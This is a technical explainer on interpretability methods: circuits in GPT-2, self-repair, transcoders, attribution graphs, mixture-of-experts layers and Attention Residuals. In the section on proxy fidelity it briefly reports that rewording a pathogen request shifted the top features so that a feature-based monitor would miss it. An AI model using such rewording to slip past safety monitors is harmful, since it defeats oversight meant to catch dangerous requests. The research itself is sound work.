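| Induction | 4 | Second "John" | Send a similar signal with the help of the previous token heads |
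| S-inhibition | 4 | Last token | Steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | 3 | Last token | Copy "Mary" to the output |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Last token | Lower the score of "Mary" |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Last token | Mostly copy names when the name movers are missing |

DLA alone could not have revealed this circuit. Nine of the heads write at earlier positions, where they have no direct effect on the answer, and the S-inhibition heads affect the answer through the name movers' queries.

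When Wang and colleagues replaced all heads outside the circuit with their average outputs, the model kept 87% of the correct name's lead. They also used the circuit to predict a mistake. If the model relies on detecting a repeated name, repeating Mary as well should confuse it. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" made the model prefer the wrong name 23.4% of the time, compared with 0.4% when the extra sentence repeated John.

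The explanation is still incomplete. Wang and colleagues searched for sets of heads whose removal affects the circuit and the full model differently, and found some that made the resulting leads differ by up to 3.09 logits. They also did not work out what the MLPs do. Removing any one MLP after the first did little harm, but removing all of them at once left the model unable to do the task. Researchers still use the task as a test case, for instance in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), and have studied it in Mamba, which has no attention heads.

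### Backup heads

The three name movers contribute more to the correct name's lead than any other heads, yet removing all three reduced the lead by only 5%. Eight other heads replaced much of their contribution. Four of these behave much like name movers, while the other four vary in what they attend to and copy. The negative name movers also changed, and one of them, head 10.7, began to increase the lead.

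McGrath and colleagues distinguish two ways in which removing a component can leave the output unchanged. Suppose the component contributes $x$ to a score. With erasure, a later component responds by contributing $-x$, so their total is zero whether or not the first one is present. With self-repair, the later component contributes nothing while the first one works, but contributes $x$ when it is missing. An erased component has no net influence on the intact model's score, whereas a component with a backup may be producing the answer. We can't distinguish these cases from the output alone, but we can by comparing each component's direct contribution before and after the removal. In the toy example, the MLP's contribution falls from 2 to 0 when we remove the head, so this is erasure.

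Wang and colleagues suggested that backup heads result from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network and so encourages redundancy. But Chinchilla, which was trained without dropout, behaved similarly. When McGrath and colleagues removed attention layers in the middle of the model, later layers made up for about 70% of the decrease in the top token's logit. In their examples, a later attention layer contributed more to that logit, and late MLPs subtracted less from it.

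Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, tested individual heads on ordinary text. They replaced a head's output with its output on unrelated text and calculated

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{direct effect}.$$

If a head contributes 0.5 to the correct token's logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. The term here covers any such compensation, including from erasure. Many heads in the later layers of several model families showed self-repair. It was usually incomplete, varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes exceeded the head's original contribution. So no single correction factor can convert the effect of removing a head into its direct contribution.

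Some of this self-repair comes from the final normalisation. A head's output often points in a similar direction to the rest of the stream, so removing it shortens the stream. The model then divides by a smaller scale, which enlarges every remaining contribution. Suppose the correct token's logit is 15 and a head contributes 0.5 of it. If removing the head enlarges everything else by 2%, the new logit is $14.5 \times 1.02 = 14.79$, so it falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda give a rough estimate that this effect offsets about 30% of a head's direct contribution on average. The effect can be larger when researchers set a head's output to zero, which is another reason to prefer replacing it with an output from another prompt. Freezing the scale during the experiment avoids the problem.

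Rushing and Nanda suggest that iterative inference could explain part of the rest, since a later head would then perform a function that an earlier head had not. In GPT-2 small, the backup heads started copying names when they received the stream that the name movers normally read. But induction heads and previous token heads do not seem to have backups, so this cannot be how all heads work.

### Components that erase earlier writes

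Elhage and colleagues saw only hints of erasure, but Janiak, Rager and colleagues (*An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, 2023) found clearer evidence in a four-layer transformer, where certain heads consistently removed what earlier heads had written. Erasure can make DLA misleading. If one head writes a vector and a later head writes its negative, DLA assigns them large contributions of opposite sign, even though together they have no effect on the output.

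Erasing can also improve the model's predictions. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) studied head 10.7, one of the two negative name movers, on ordinary web text. Given "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" again because it has already appeared. Head 10.7 attends back to "love" and lowers its score, which makes the correct word, "war", more likely. To measure how much of the head's behaviour this mechanism, which they call copy suppression, explains, they removed everything the head does except lower the scores of words that had appeared earlier in the text and that the model was already predicting. This preserved 76.9% of the head's effect on the model's predictions.

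McDougall and colleagues also tested the head's weights by using each word's unembedding vector as the query input. The head's strongest match was with that same word for 95.72% of the vocabulary. So the head appears to detect the model's upcoming prediction by reading vocabulary directions in the stream, much as the logit lens does.

Copy suppression explains part of the self-repair in the name task. The name movers predict "Mary", which appears earlier in the prompt, so the negative heads suppress it. When the name movers are removed, the negative heads have less to suppress. McDougall and colleagues attributed 39% of the self-repair to the two negative heads and found that the backup heads work by a different mechanism.

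Individual neurons can erase contributions too. Rushing and Nanda removed one head in Llama-7B and looked at the tokens where its direct contribution had been largest. On more than 40% of these tokens, a single neuron in the last MLP, out of 11,008, made up for at least 10% of that contribution. Many of the neurons that compensate most do so by erasing less once the head is removed, but these neurons differ from prompt to prompt. For a head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most important for more than 16% of the tokens examined, so an analyst cannot identify a few erasing neurons once and correct for them everywhere.

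## Attribution graphs

Direct logit attribution measures what each component contributes directly to the logits, but it can't trace how one component's output affected a later MLP. An attribution graph adds these intermediate steps. For a single prompt, it shows which features activated which later features, and how those features raised or lowered the next token's score.

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes the method and tests it mainly on an 18-layer research model at Anthropic. Its companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025), applies the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then one of the company's production models. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues describe how researchers from Anthropic, EleutherAI, Google DeepMind and other groups later replicated and extended the work.

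### Transcoders

SAE features are awkward units for such a graph. If we train one SAE before an MLP and another after it, the influence of a feature in the first on a feature in the second passes through thousands of non-linear neurons. A transcoder avoids this by imitating the MLP. It takes the MLP's input $x$ and predicts its output $y$:

$$a = \phi(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{y} = W_{\text{dec}}\,a + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

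The function $\phi$ sets most entries of $a$ to zero. The formula is the same as an SAE's, but training compares $\hat{y}$ with the MLP's output instead of with $x$. A transcoder is therefore a very wide MLP with few active units. Each unit, or feature, reads the stream along its encoder vector and writes along its decoder vector.

Training a transcoder requires a block with a defined input and output at each position, but the model doesn't need to add that output to anything.

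Dunefsky and colleagues (2024), in *Transcoders find interpretable LLM feature circuits*, trained transcoders on models with 120 million to 1.4 billion parameters and found that the transcoders were at least as sparse, faithful and interpretable as SAEs. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, compared the two tools on a model whose true units they knew. They trained a five-layer transformer on children's stories and let only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP be active at once. They then trained an SAE and a transcoder of matching size on the middle MLP, and compared each neuron's output vector with the closest direction each tool had learned. The average cosine similarity was 0.709 for the transcoder and 0.465 for the SAE. This test favours transcoders because the MLP has exactly the form of a transcoder, but the transcoder still recovered the neurons only approximately.

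### Cross-layer transcoders

Separate transcoders for each layer tend to learn the same feature many times, as SAEs do, partly because the model has to rewrite information to keep it readable as the stream grows. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) points out that the graph then has several nodes for what is conceptually one computation.

Ameisen and colleagues therefore used a cross-layer transcoder (CLT). A feature in a CLT reads the stream at one layer but can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one:

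$$a^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\,x^{\ell}), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\,a^{\ell'}.$$

JumpReLU keeps values above a learned threshold and sets the rest to zero. Training fits all layers together by minimising the total squared error plus a penalty on active features.

The largest CLT for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, an average of 88 active per token, and a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5%. The largest for Haiku had 30 million features, an average of 235 active per token, and an error of 21.7%. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that a CLT with 2 million features for Gemma 2 2B would take about 210 hours to train on one H100 GPU, and one with 5 million features for the 9B model would take about 3,844 hours.

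Cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) shorten the paths in attribution graphs. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", per-layer transcoders gave a path with seven Copenhagen features in a row. The CLT merged these into features at layer 1. In graphs for a prompt of this kind, the average path from input to output had 2.3 steps with a CLT and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders.

But the merged graph may no longer match the order of the model's steps. The per-layer graph also showed Copenhagen and Denmark features strengthening each other over several layers. The CLT graph did not show this, so it is simpler but wrong if the model really does it.

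### Making the model linear for one prompt

Ameisen and colleagues build what they call a replacement model by replacing every MLP's output with the transcoder's prediction and letting the attention blocks run as usual. With the largest CLT for the 18-layer model, the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. They tested only prompts where the original model predicted the correct token with less than 80% confidence, which is a harder test than ordinary text.

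Errors in early layers change what later transcoders read, so they build up. To study a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues make three further changes:

1. They add the transcoder's error at each layer and position, as a constant vector.
2. They freeze the attention patterns at the values from the original run.
3. They freeze the scales in every normalisation.

The result, the local replacement model, reproduces all of the original model's activations and logits on that prompt. This match isn't evidence that the features are right, because even with an untrained transcoder, the error vectors would add back whatever the features missed.

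Freezing the attention weights works because it makes each head's output linear in the vectors the head reads. This also holds for sliding-window attention, where positions outside the window have a weight of zero. A block that stayed non-linear with its weights fixed would need a trained replacement. After freezing, the only remaining non-linear steps are the features' thresholds.

### Edges

The graph has nodes for the prompt's token embeddings, the active features, the errors, and the most likely output tokens. Let $a_s$ be the activation of a source feature $s$, $d_s^{\ell}$ its decoder vector for layer $\ell$, and $e_t$ the encoder vector of a target feature $t$. The edge between them is

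$$E_{s \to t} = a_s \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} e_t^\top J_{\ell}\, d_s^{\ell}.$$

The matrix $J_{\ell}$ carries a vector from the source's position at layer $\ell$ to the target's position at layer $\ell_t$ in the frozen model. It is a sum over all routes between the two points. Each step of a route either follows the skip path, which leaves the vector unchanged, or passes through a head, which multiplies it by $A_{ij}\,W_O W_V$. For an output node, the unembedding direction replaces $e_t$.

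Edges, like the terms in direct logit attribution, depend on additive updates to the residual stream. *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (2026) gives this as the reason the attribution can be linear. Apart from constant biases, the edges into a feature add up to its pre-activation, which is its value before the threshold.

We can extend the toy model to show this. Suppose an earlier MLP writes $(0, 2.5)$ at an earlier token and nothing at the last token. At the earlier token, its transcoder has one active feature, $s$, with activation 2 and decoder vector $(0, 1)$, so it leaves an error of $(0, 0.5)$. The head puts weight 0.8 on the earlier token and its matrices copy only the second coordinate, so it writes $0.8 \times 2.5 = 2$ to that coordinate, as before. The toy model's original MLP is already a perfect transcoder with one feature, $t$, which reads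 $(0, 1)$ and writes $(1/2, -1/2)$.

The edge from $s$ to $t$ is $2 \times 0.8 \times 1 = 1.6$. The other edges follow in the same way:

| Source | Edge to $t$ | Edge to A's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding of the last token | 0 | 1 |
| Feature $s$ | 1.6 | −1.6 |
| Error at the earlier token | 0.4 | −0.4 |
| Feature $t$ | – | 2 |
| Sum | 2 | 1 |

Feature $s$ lowers A's lead by 1.6 directly and raises it by 1.6 through $t$, so switching $s$ off leaves the lead at 1. Direct logit attribution would have shown a head and an MLP with opposite effects on the lead, but not that $s$ was largely responsible for both.

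The edges give exact predictions of changes only while no feature crosses its threshold. If we set $s$ to −2, the pre-activation of $t$ becomes −1.2, so $t$ switches off and A's lead rises to 2.2. Adding up the edges would have predicted no change in the lead.

A route that uses only the skip path has a fixed weight, the product of decoder and encoder vectors, which is one of the virtual weights described by Elhage and colleagues. Frozen attention makes the other routes specific to a prompt, as *DifFRACT* (2026) notes when it applies the method to an image generator. Ameisen and colleagues tried to use virtual weights to map the whole model, but many of the largest weights connected unrelated features. Millions of features share the stream, so some pairs overlap even though they are never active together. Weighting each connection by how often its two features are active together made the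 map easier to read, but this can hide features that work by keeping others inactive.

### Pruning

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To find the important ones, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge and rescale the edges into each node so that they sum to one. If $M$ is the resulting matrix, the influence of each node on every other along all paths is

$$B = M + M^2 + M^3 + \cdots = (I - M)^{-1} - I.$$

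In the toy example, the four edges into A's lead become 0.2, 0.32, 0.08 and 0.4, and the two edges into $t$ become 0.8 and 0.2. Feature $s$ has an influence of $0.32 + 0.4 \times 0.8 = 0.64$, more than $t$ has, even though the net effect of $s$ on the lead is zero. High influence therefore means that much of the computation passes through a feature, but removing that feature may not change the answer.

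By default, researchers keep the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the output, then the edges that account for about 98% of the remaining influence. This typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of 10 and the number of edges by a factor of 500. Graphs often still have hundreds of nodes, so researchers group similar features by hand, which takes judgement. For instance, Haiku had no single feature for saying "during" that was active on all twelve prompts where it gave that word.

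### Testing a graph

A graph describes the local replacement model, so any conclusions we draw from it about the original model are hypotheses. To test them, Ameisen and colleagues change a group of features in the original model, often by reversing the sign of their activations, and measure the effect on later features and the answer. They freeze the attention patterns during the test.

An attribution graph of Haiku adding 36 and 59 had one path for the last digit of the sum and others for its approximate size. Reversing the features for a number ending in 6 left the features for a sum near 92 mostly intact, but Haiku answered 98 instead of 95. This is good evidence that the model computes the last digit separately from the approximate size.

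Some successful tests are weaker evidence than others. With attention frozen, the effect of one feature on the next almost has to agree with the graph, since both come from the same dot product, so only effects further along the path are informative. Ameisen and colleagues also tried several ranges of layers and used the one with the largest effect, and they often had to set features to negative multiples of their original values before the output changed much.

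The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that traces back to the prompt's tokens rather than to error nodes. In the toy, the score is 0.84 if $s$ gets all its input from its own token. In the 18-layer model, on one prompt from a patent document, it was 0.61 with a CLT and 0.37 with per-layer transcoders. Completeness, which gives partial credit for explaining the inputs to important nodes, was nearly equal, at 0.80 with the CLT and 0.78 with per-layer transcoders.

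Across 20 prompts, one feature's influence on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature from the original model. The local replacement model matched the original's responses to changes less reliably. One layer after a change, the two models' responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over later layers. These results support using a graph to suggest which features interact within a few layers, but give much less reason to trust a long chain of interactions without testing it.

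### Why attention looked where it did

The largest gap in these graphs is that they freeze attention patterns. An edge can show that a head moved information from one token to another, but the attention weight, 0.8 in the toy example, is held fixed. If $s$ made the head attend to the source token, the graph would not show it.

Attribution graphs can fail to show why a model attends to a particular token. If a text mentions Aunt Sally and "Aunt" appears again later, a model can predict "Sally" with an induction head, which attends to the token that followed the previous "Aunt". Haiku's graph for such a prompt had edges from the earlier "Sally" to the output, but didn't show why the model attended to that token. On a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traced the answer "B" to the letter beside 1945, but didn't show how the model identified 1945 as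 correct. Older methods sometimes explain attention better. When Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small picks a name, they used path patching to the heads' queries to find what determined where the heads attended.

In principle, attention scores can also be split among features. Before the conversion to weights, and leaving aside normalisation and position, a head's score for looking from position $i$ to position $j$ is the dot product of a query and a key. If $x_i$ is a sum of vectors $u_p$ and $x_j$ is a sum of vectors $v_q$, then

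$$(W_Q x_i)^\top (W_K x_j) = \sum_{p}\sum_{q} u_p^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, v_q.$$

Each term measures the contribution of a pair of features, one at the attending position and one at the position it attends to. This again requires the stream to be a plain sum. It also produces many terms, since a hundred vectors at each position give 10,000 pairs. Ameisen and colleagues also warn that one pattern of behaviour may be spread across several heads.

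The research group OpenMOSS has built graphs of this kind. Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) announced public support for them on Qwen3-1.7B in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*. OpenMOSS replaces attention as well as the MLPs, using sparse attention units called Lorsa. For each unit, the graph lists the features and pairs of features that contributed most to where it attended. These lists supply the kind of explanation that was missing, but Lin and colleagues report no figures for how faithful the enlarged replacement is, and each additional trained part can add errors.

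Graphs also leave out inactive features, though a model may behave as it does because a feature is inactive. Lindsey and colleagues found that features for familiar names suppress features that lead Haiku to say it can't answer, but they had to compare prompts with known and unknown names to see this. Error nodes are another gap, because nothing in the graph explains them. When Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a request for malware written with scrambled capitals and spelling, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace why the model refused.

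### Mixture-of-experts layers

Many recent models replace each MLP with a mixture-of-experts layer, which contains many small MLPs and a router that chooses a few of them for each token. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) writes the output as

$$\mathrm{MoE}(x) = \sum_{i \in S(x)} g_i(x)\,E_i(x),$$

where $S(x)$ is the set of experts with the highest router scores, $E_i$ is an expert, and the weights $g_i(x)$ are positive or zero and sum to one. The table uses dimensions from *An Empirical Study of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026) and, for the last row, *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026). The neuron counts are products of these dimensions.

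| Model | Stream width | Experts per layer | Used per token | Neurons per layer | Neurons used per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 2,880 | 32 | 4 | 92,160 | 11,520 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 2,048 | 128 | 8 | 98,304 | 6,144 |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 2,816 | 128, plus 1 always on | 9 | 92,224 | 7,744 |
| Qwen 3.5-35B-A3B | 2,048 | 256, plus 1 always on | 9 | 131,584 | 4,608 |

In a mixture-of-experts model, the layer still reads one vector from the residual stream at each position and adds one vector back, so a transcoder can imitate the whole layer, including the router, and the edge formula does not change. The layer may be harder to imitate, however, because a tiny change in $x$ can switch the expert and make the output jump. The resulting graph would also not show which expert produced the output.

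Alternatively, an analyst could train a transcoder for each expert and freeze the router's choices and weights. The layer's output would then be a sum of separate, identifiable writes. But the graph would not explain why the router chose those experts, just as freezing attention leaves the attention patterns unexplained. Each routed expert's transcoder would also have less training data, because a routed expert in Qwen 3.5-35B-A3B processes only about 3% of tokens on average.

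Few transcoders for mixture-of-experts models are public. *circuit-tracer*, a software library by Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), offers a CLT for GPT-OSS-20B, the only such model on its list. Its documentation gives no faithfulness figures, so it is unclear whether the results from ordinary MLPs carry over. In *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026) trained crosscoders, a related tool, on small five-layer mixture-of-experts and dense models. A crosscoder learns one dictionary for several sets of activations, so it can be used to compare what two models represent, but it does not replace the experts' computation.

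Experts might themselves serve as nodes. *The Expert Strikes Back* argues that sparse routing pushes each neuron and each expert towards a single role, and reports finding experts for narrow tasks such as closing brackets in LaTeX. Korznikov and colleagues are less optimistic. They cite evidence that the units these models activate still respond to unrelated things, and note that the models' designers chose the architecture to save computation.

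### Does the stand-in hold up?

Barez and colleagues list the fidelity of such proxies among the field's open problems. The most detailed criticism of it so far is a formal one by Ladner and Althoff (2026). In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, they tested whether SAEs and transcoders give the same interpretation when a sentence is reworded. They compared the 20 most active features before and after rewording, dividing the number of shared features by the number that appear in either list. A score of 0.33 means half of each list is shared. The table gives averages over layers for three of the five models.

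| Model | Tool | One synonym | Synonyms throughout | Rewritten by a language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | SAE | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| GPT-2 | Transcoder | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B | SAE | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Transcoder | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | SAE | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Transcoder | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.35 |

In the paper's opening example, rewording a request about growing a pathogen changed the main features to ones about workplace culture, so a monitor that relied on the main features would have let the reworded request through.

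These scores do not by themselves show that the tools are unfaithful, because the model may also process the new wording differently. Ladner and Althoff acknowledge this and found that replacing one word with a synonym changed the model's own prediction 21% of the time. They therefore also bounded the largest difference, in any coordinate, between an MLP's output and its transcoder's over a region of activations around a sentence. They used formal verification to find an upper limit and deliberate attacks to find a lower one. In GPT-2, both limits rose in later layers, and the gap was generally larger for transcoders than for SAEs. These limits describe the worst case, and some points in the region may not correspond to any real sentence.

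Error nodes partly address the mismatch between the local replacement model and the original, since they make the replacement exact for the prompt under study. Ladner and Althoff object that correcting each prompt separately partly defeats the purpose of reproducing the model's mechanism. Their objection is strongest for monitoring, which relies on the same features across many inputs, and weaker for a single-prompt graph whose main steps researchers have confirmed in the original model.

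Training can reduce the gap. When Ladner and Althoff fine-tuned a GPT-2 SAE to stay accurate over whole regions, the verified upper bound on its error fell by about 90%, and the SAE used 81% fewer features. Even so, only two or three of the top 20 features were guaranteed to survive rewording, and Ladner and Althoff attribute this largely to the fragility of GPT-2 itself.

Korznikov and colleagues don't need a stand-in, because the neurons of their sparse transformer can serve directly as nodes. For a story about a hungry boy looking for something to eat, 11 neurons were enough to give the word "eat" 95% of its original probability. In 14 of 15 further examples, 50 or fewer neurons were enough to do the same. But these are tiny models of simple stories, and the approach requires training a new model rather than explaining an existing one.

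## When the skip path rescales, gates or selects earlier outputs

Attribution graphs depend on a skip path that carries every write to later layers unchanged. Some designs rescale the stream after each addition, and others use gates that let older writes fade. In Attention Residuals (AttnRes), a recent design, each layer sets how much of every earlier output it reads. To use interpretability tools on these models, an analyst needs to know how much weight a write still has when a later layer reads it.

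### One formula for all the designs

Number the sublayers from 1. Let $v_0$ be the embedding, $v_i$ the vector that sublayer $i$ writes, and $h_l$ the vector that sublayer $l$ reads. All of these designs then have the form

$$h_l = \sum_{i=0}^{l-1} c(i,l)\,v_i.$$

The unembedding reads a final vector of the same form. In a standard pre-norm transformer, every coefficient $c(i,l)$ is 1. In *Attention Residuals*, Moonshot AI's Kimi Team (2026), which developed AttnRes, works out the coefficients for several other designs.

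If the normalisation after sublayer $j$ of a post-norm model divides by a scale $s_j$, the update is $h_{j+1} = (h_j + v_j)/s_j$. Each write is therefore divided by the scale at its own sublayer and at every later one. In the toy model, the head brings the stream to $(1, 2)$, and post-norm divides this by 1.58 to give $(0.63, 1.26)$. The MLP now reads 1.26, so it writes $(0.63, -0.63)$. The sum, $(1.26, 0.63)$, already has a scale of 1. The embedding and the head therefore have a coefficient of 0.63, and the MLP has a coefficient of 1.

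Highway networks, from 2015, use gates. A gate $g_j$ between 0 and 1, which the network computes from the stream, sets the balance between old and new:

$$h_{j+1} = (1 - g_j)\,h_j + g_j\,v_j.$$

A write starts with the coefficient $g_i$, and each later gate removes a fraction of it. If all the gates are 0.2, the write keeps about 11% of its initial coefficient after ten more sublayers, because $0.8^{10} \approx 0.11$.

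| Design | Coefficient of $v_i$, for $i \ge 1$ | Varies with the prompt | What a sublayer can draw on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard pre-norm | $1$ | No | One running vector |
| Learned scale on each write | $\lambda_i$ | No | One running vector |
| Post-norm | $\prod_{j=i}^{l-1} 1/s_j$ | Yes | One running vector |
| Highway | $g_i \prod_{j=i+1}^{l-1}(1-g_j)$ | Yes | One running vector |
| DenseFormer | A learned number for each pair $(i,l)$ | No | All earlier outputs |
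| Full AttnRes | A softmax weight $\alpha_{i \to l}$ | Yes | All earlier outputs |

The table leaves out that post-norm models usually also multiply each coordinate by a learned constant, and that highway networks can have a separate gate for each coordinate. In these cases, the coefficient is a list of $d$ numbers instead of one.

When learned scales are the same for every prompt, an analyst can multiply each sublayer's output matrix by its scale $\lambda_i$ and get a standard model that computes the same function. In DenseFormer, the coefficient also depends on which sublayer reads the output, so it can't be absorbed into the output matrix this way. The link between any two sublayers still has a fixed strength that an analyst can calculate from the parameters.

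In post-norm and highway models, the analyst has to record the scales or gates during a run. If those values are held fixed, the terms of the sum add up to the final vector, so direct logit attribution works as before. A steering vector also persists, though later scales and gates change its size. Most importantly, these models still pass a single vector from one sublayer to the next at each position, so the stream is still a complete state even though it is no longer a plain sum.

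### How Attention Residuals work

The Kimi Team designed AttnRes to fix a weakness of the plain sum. In a pre-norm model the stream gets longer with depth, so later layers have to write longer and longer vectors to have much influence. A layer also can't recover one earlier output from the total. Ordinary attention solves a similar problem for text by letting each position select among earlier positions, and AttnRes applies the same idea to depth. For each token, sublayer $l$ of a model with full AttnRes gets its input as follows:

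1. The model keeps the embedding $v_0$ and all earlier outputs $v_1, \dots, v_{l-1}$ as separate vectors.
2. It applies RMSNorm to a copy of each one to make a key. This stops an output from getting a high weight just because it is long.
3. It takes the dot product of each key with $w_l$, a learned query vector that belongs to sublayer $l$ and is the same for every token.
4. A softmax turns these scores into positive weights that sum to one:

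$$\alpha_{i \to l} = \frac{\exp\!\big(w_l^\top \mathrm{RMSNorm}(v_i)\big)}{\sum_{j=0}^{l-1}\exp\!\big(w_l^\top \mathrm{RMSNorm}(v_j)\big)}.$$

5. The input $h_l$ is the weighted average of the original vectors $v_i$, and the sublayer's output joins the list as $v_l$.

The queries are fixed after training, but the keys come from the text, so the weights differ from token to token. All queries start at zero, so every layer begins training with an equal average of all earlier outputs.

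Storing every output takes a lot of memory in a large model, and training also requires sending the outputs between machines. Block AttnRes reduces both the memory and the communication by dividing the sublayers into blocks, usually about eight in total. Within a block, outputs add up in the ordinary way, and the model stores the completed sum as one vector. The first sublayer of the next block reads a weighted average of the embedding and all completed blocks, and the sublayers after it also include the current block's partial sum. The model takes one last weighted average before the unembedding. Each average therefore applies the same coefficient to every sublayer output in a completed block.

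The Kimi Team trained two models with 48 billion parameters each, 3 billion of them active per token, on 1.4 trillion tokens. One had standard residual connections, and the other used Block AttnRes with nine blocks of six sublayers. AttnRes raised the score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, from 36.9 to 44.4. It also raised a mathematics score from 53.5 to 57.1 and MMLU from 73.5 to 74.6. The two models tied on MMLU-Pro, and AttnRes did better on the other benchmarks. These results compare only one pair of models, but AttnRes also had a lower loss at all five smaller sizes the team tried. The team's fitted curves suggest a standard model would need 1.25 times as much computation to match Block AttnRes. Block AttnRes added less than 4% to training time and less than 2% to response time.

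### Released models with AttnRes

At least one flagship model uses AttnRes. Moonshot's announcement of Kimi K3 (Kimi, 2026) describes K3 as the company's most capable model and says it is built on Attention Residuals. According to the technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026), the model has 2.8 trillion parameters, 104 billion of them active per token, and its full weights are public. The report puts K3's scaling efficiency at about 2.5 times that of its predecessor, but this figure covers several changes to the architecture and training, so it does not show how much AttnRes contributed.

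According to Su's *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026), K3 implements the method by grouping its 93 layers into eight blocks, and each sublayer selects from at most nine vectors, including the embedding, of 7,168 numbers each. Moonshot released a successor, K3.1 Pro, in November 2026. Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* describes its main attention change, which affects 24 of the 93 layers, and mentions no change to the residual path.

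*AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a model from outside Moonshot that also uses Block AttnRes, with each block covering four transformer layers. Moonshot's earlier Kimi Linear 48B release does not use AttnRes, although the Kimi Team used the same architecture for its AttnRes experiment. Raschka points out in *Attention Residuals* that the released version adds its outputs in the ordinary way.

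K3 is too large for most researchers to run. Su trained and released AttnRes models with 0.5, 1 and 4 billion parameters, which are more practical for testing interpretability tools. Neither Su nor the Kimi Team set out to test such tools, so the consequences below are deductions from the equations, except where a measurement is mentioned.

### Attribution with measured weights

Direct logit attribution needs only one change, which is to multiply each write by its weight in the final average. Suppose the toy model uses full AttnRes, its three writes stay as they were, and the output weights are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. The final vector is then

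$$0.2\,(1, 0) + 0.3\,(0, 2) + 0.5\,(1, -1) = (0.7,\; 0.1).$$

| Component | Write | Output weight | Contribution to A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | $(1, 0)$ | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Attention head | $(0, 2)$ | 0.3 | −0.6 |
| MLP | $(1, -1)$ | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Sum | $(0.7, 0.1)$ | 1 | 0.6 |

The split into heads and neurons still works because each one still writes an identifiable vector. In Block AttnRes, every component in a block gets the block's weight.

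Researchers may also be able to concentrate on a few terms. Su measured the effective number of sources in each average, which is 1 when a single source has all the weight. In a model with 0.5 billion parameters and eight blocks, the final average effectively used 3.6 of its nine sources. With full AttnRes, it used 19 of 49.

Removing a component is harder to interpret than before, because it can change the weights too. A query of about $(-0.85, -0.56)$ produces the toy's output weights. If we set the head's write to zero, leave the MLP's write alone and freeze the weights, A's lead rises from 0.6 to 1.2. If we let the model recompute the weights, the zero vector gets a score of 0, which is higher than the scores of the other two sources. Its weight rises from 0.3 to 0.49, the other weights shrink, and A's lead is only 0.88. If we take the head out of the softmax, the lead is 1.71. These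 are all reasonable ways of removing the same write, but they give different answers, so researchers will have to report which one they used. Replacing the write with one from another prompt, as in activation patching, at least avoids giving weight to a zero vector.

Su's analysis separates the two effects for a small change. If source $v_i$ changes by $dv_i$ and its score changes by $dz_i$, the average $h$ changes by

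$$dh = \alpha_i\,dv_i + \alpha_i\,(v_i - h)\,dz_i.$$

The first term passes on the change itself. The second moves the average towards $v_i$ if its score rose and away from it if the score fell. Frozen-weight attribution includes only the first term.

Attribution graphs need the same correction. Researchers can still train transcoders as usual. To draw an edge, they freeze the depth weights along with the attention patterns and multiply each direct path by the depth weight that the target's layer applies to the source. AttnRes rescales the virtual weight between two sublayers for every token, which makes it harder to map a whole model from its parameters alone.

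The graph would again leave out why the weights had the values they did, but this gap should be easier to fill than the one for attention patterns. An attention score splits into terms for pairs of features. Because a depth score has a fixed query, it is a sum over the features in the source once the normalisation is frozen, so a hundred features give only a hundred terms. The Kimi Team found that queries computed from the text gave a slightly lower loss, 1.731 instead of 1.737, but decided against them because of the overhead. In a model that did use them, depth scores would also split into pairs of features.

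### From one vector to a set

In an AttnRes model, $h_l$ is an average of the stored vectors made for one sublayer, and the next sublayer makes its own. The complete state at a given depth is therefore not $h_l$ but the full set of stored vectors at every position. In Block AttnRes, these are the embedding, the completed blocks and the partial sum.

If Qasim and colleagues repeated their replacement test on an AttnRes model and replaced only $h_l$, sublayer $l$'s output would change, but later sublayers would still have all the outputs stored in the original run. To carry over the whole computation, the researchers would need to replace all of those stored outputs.

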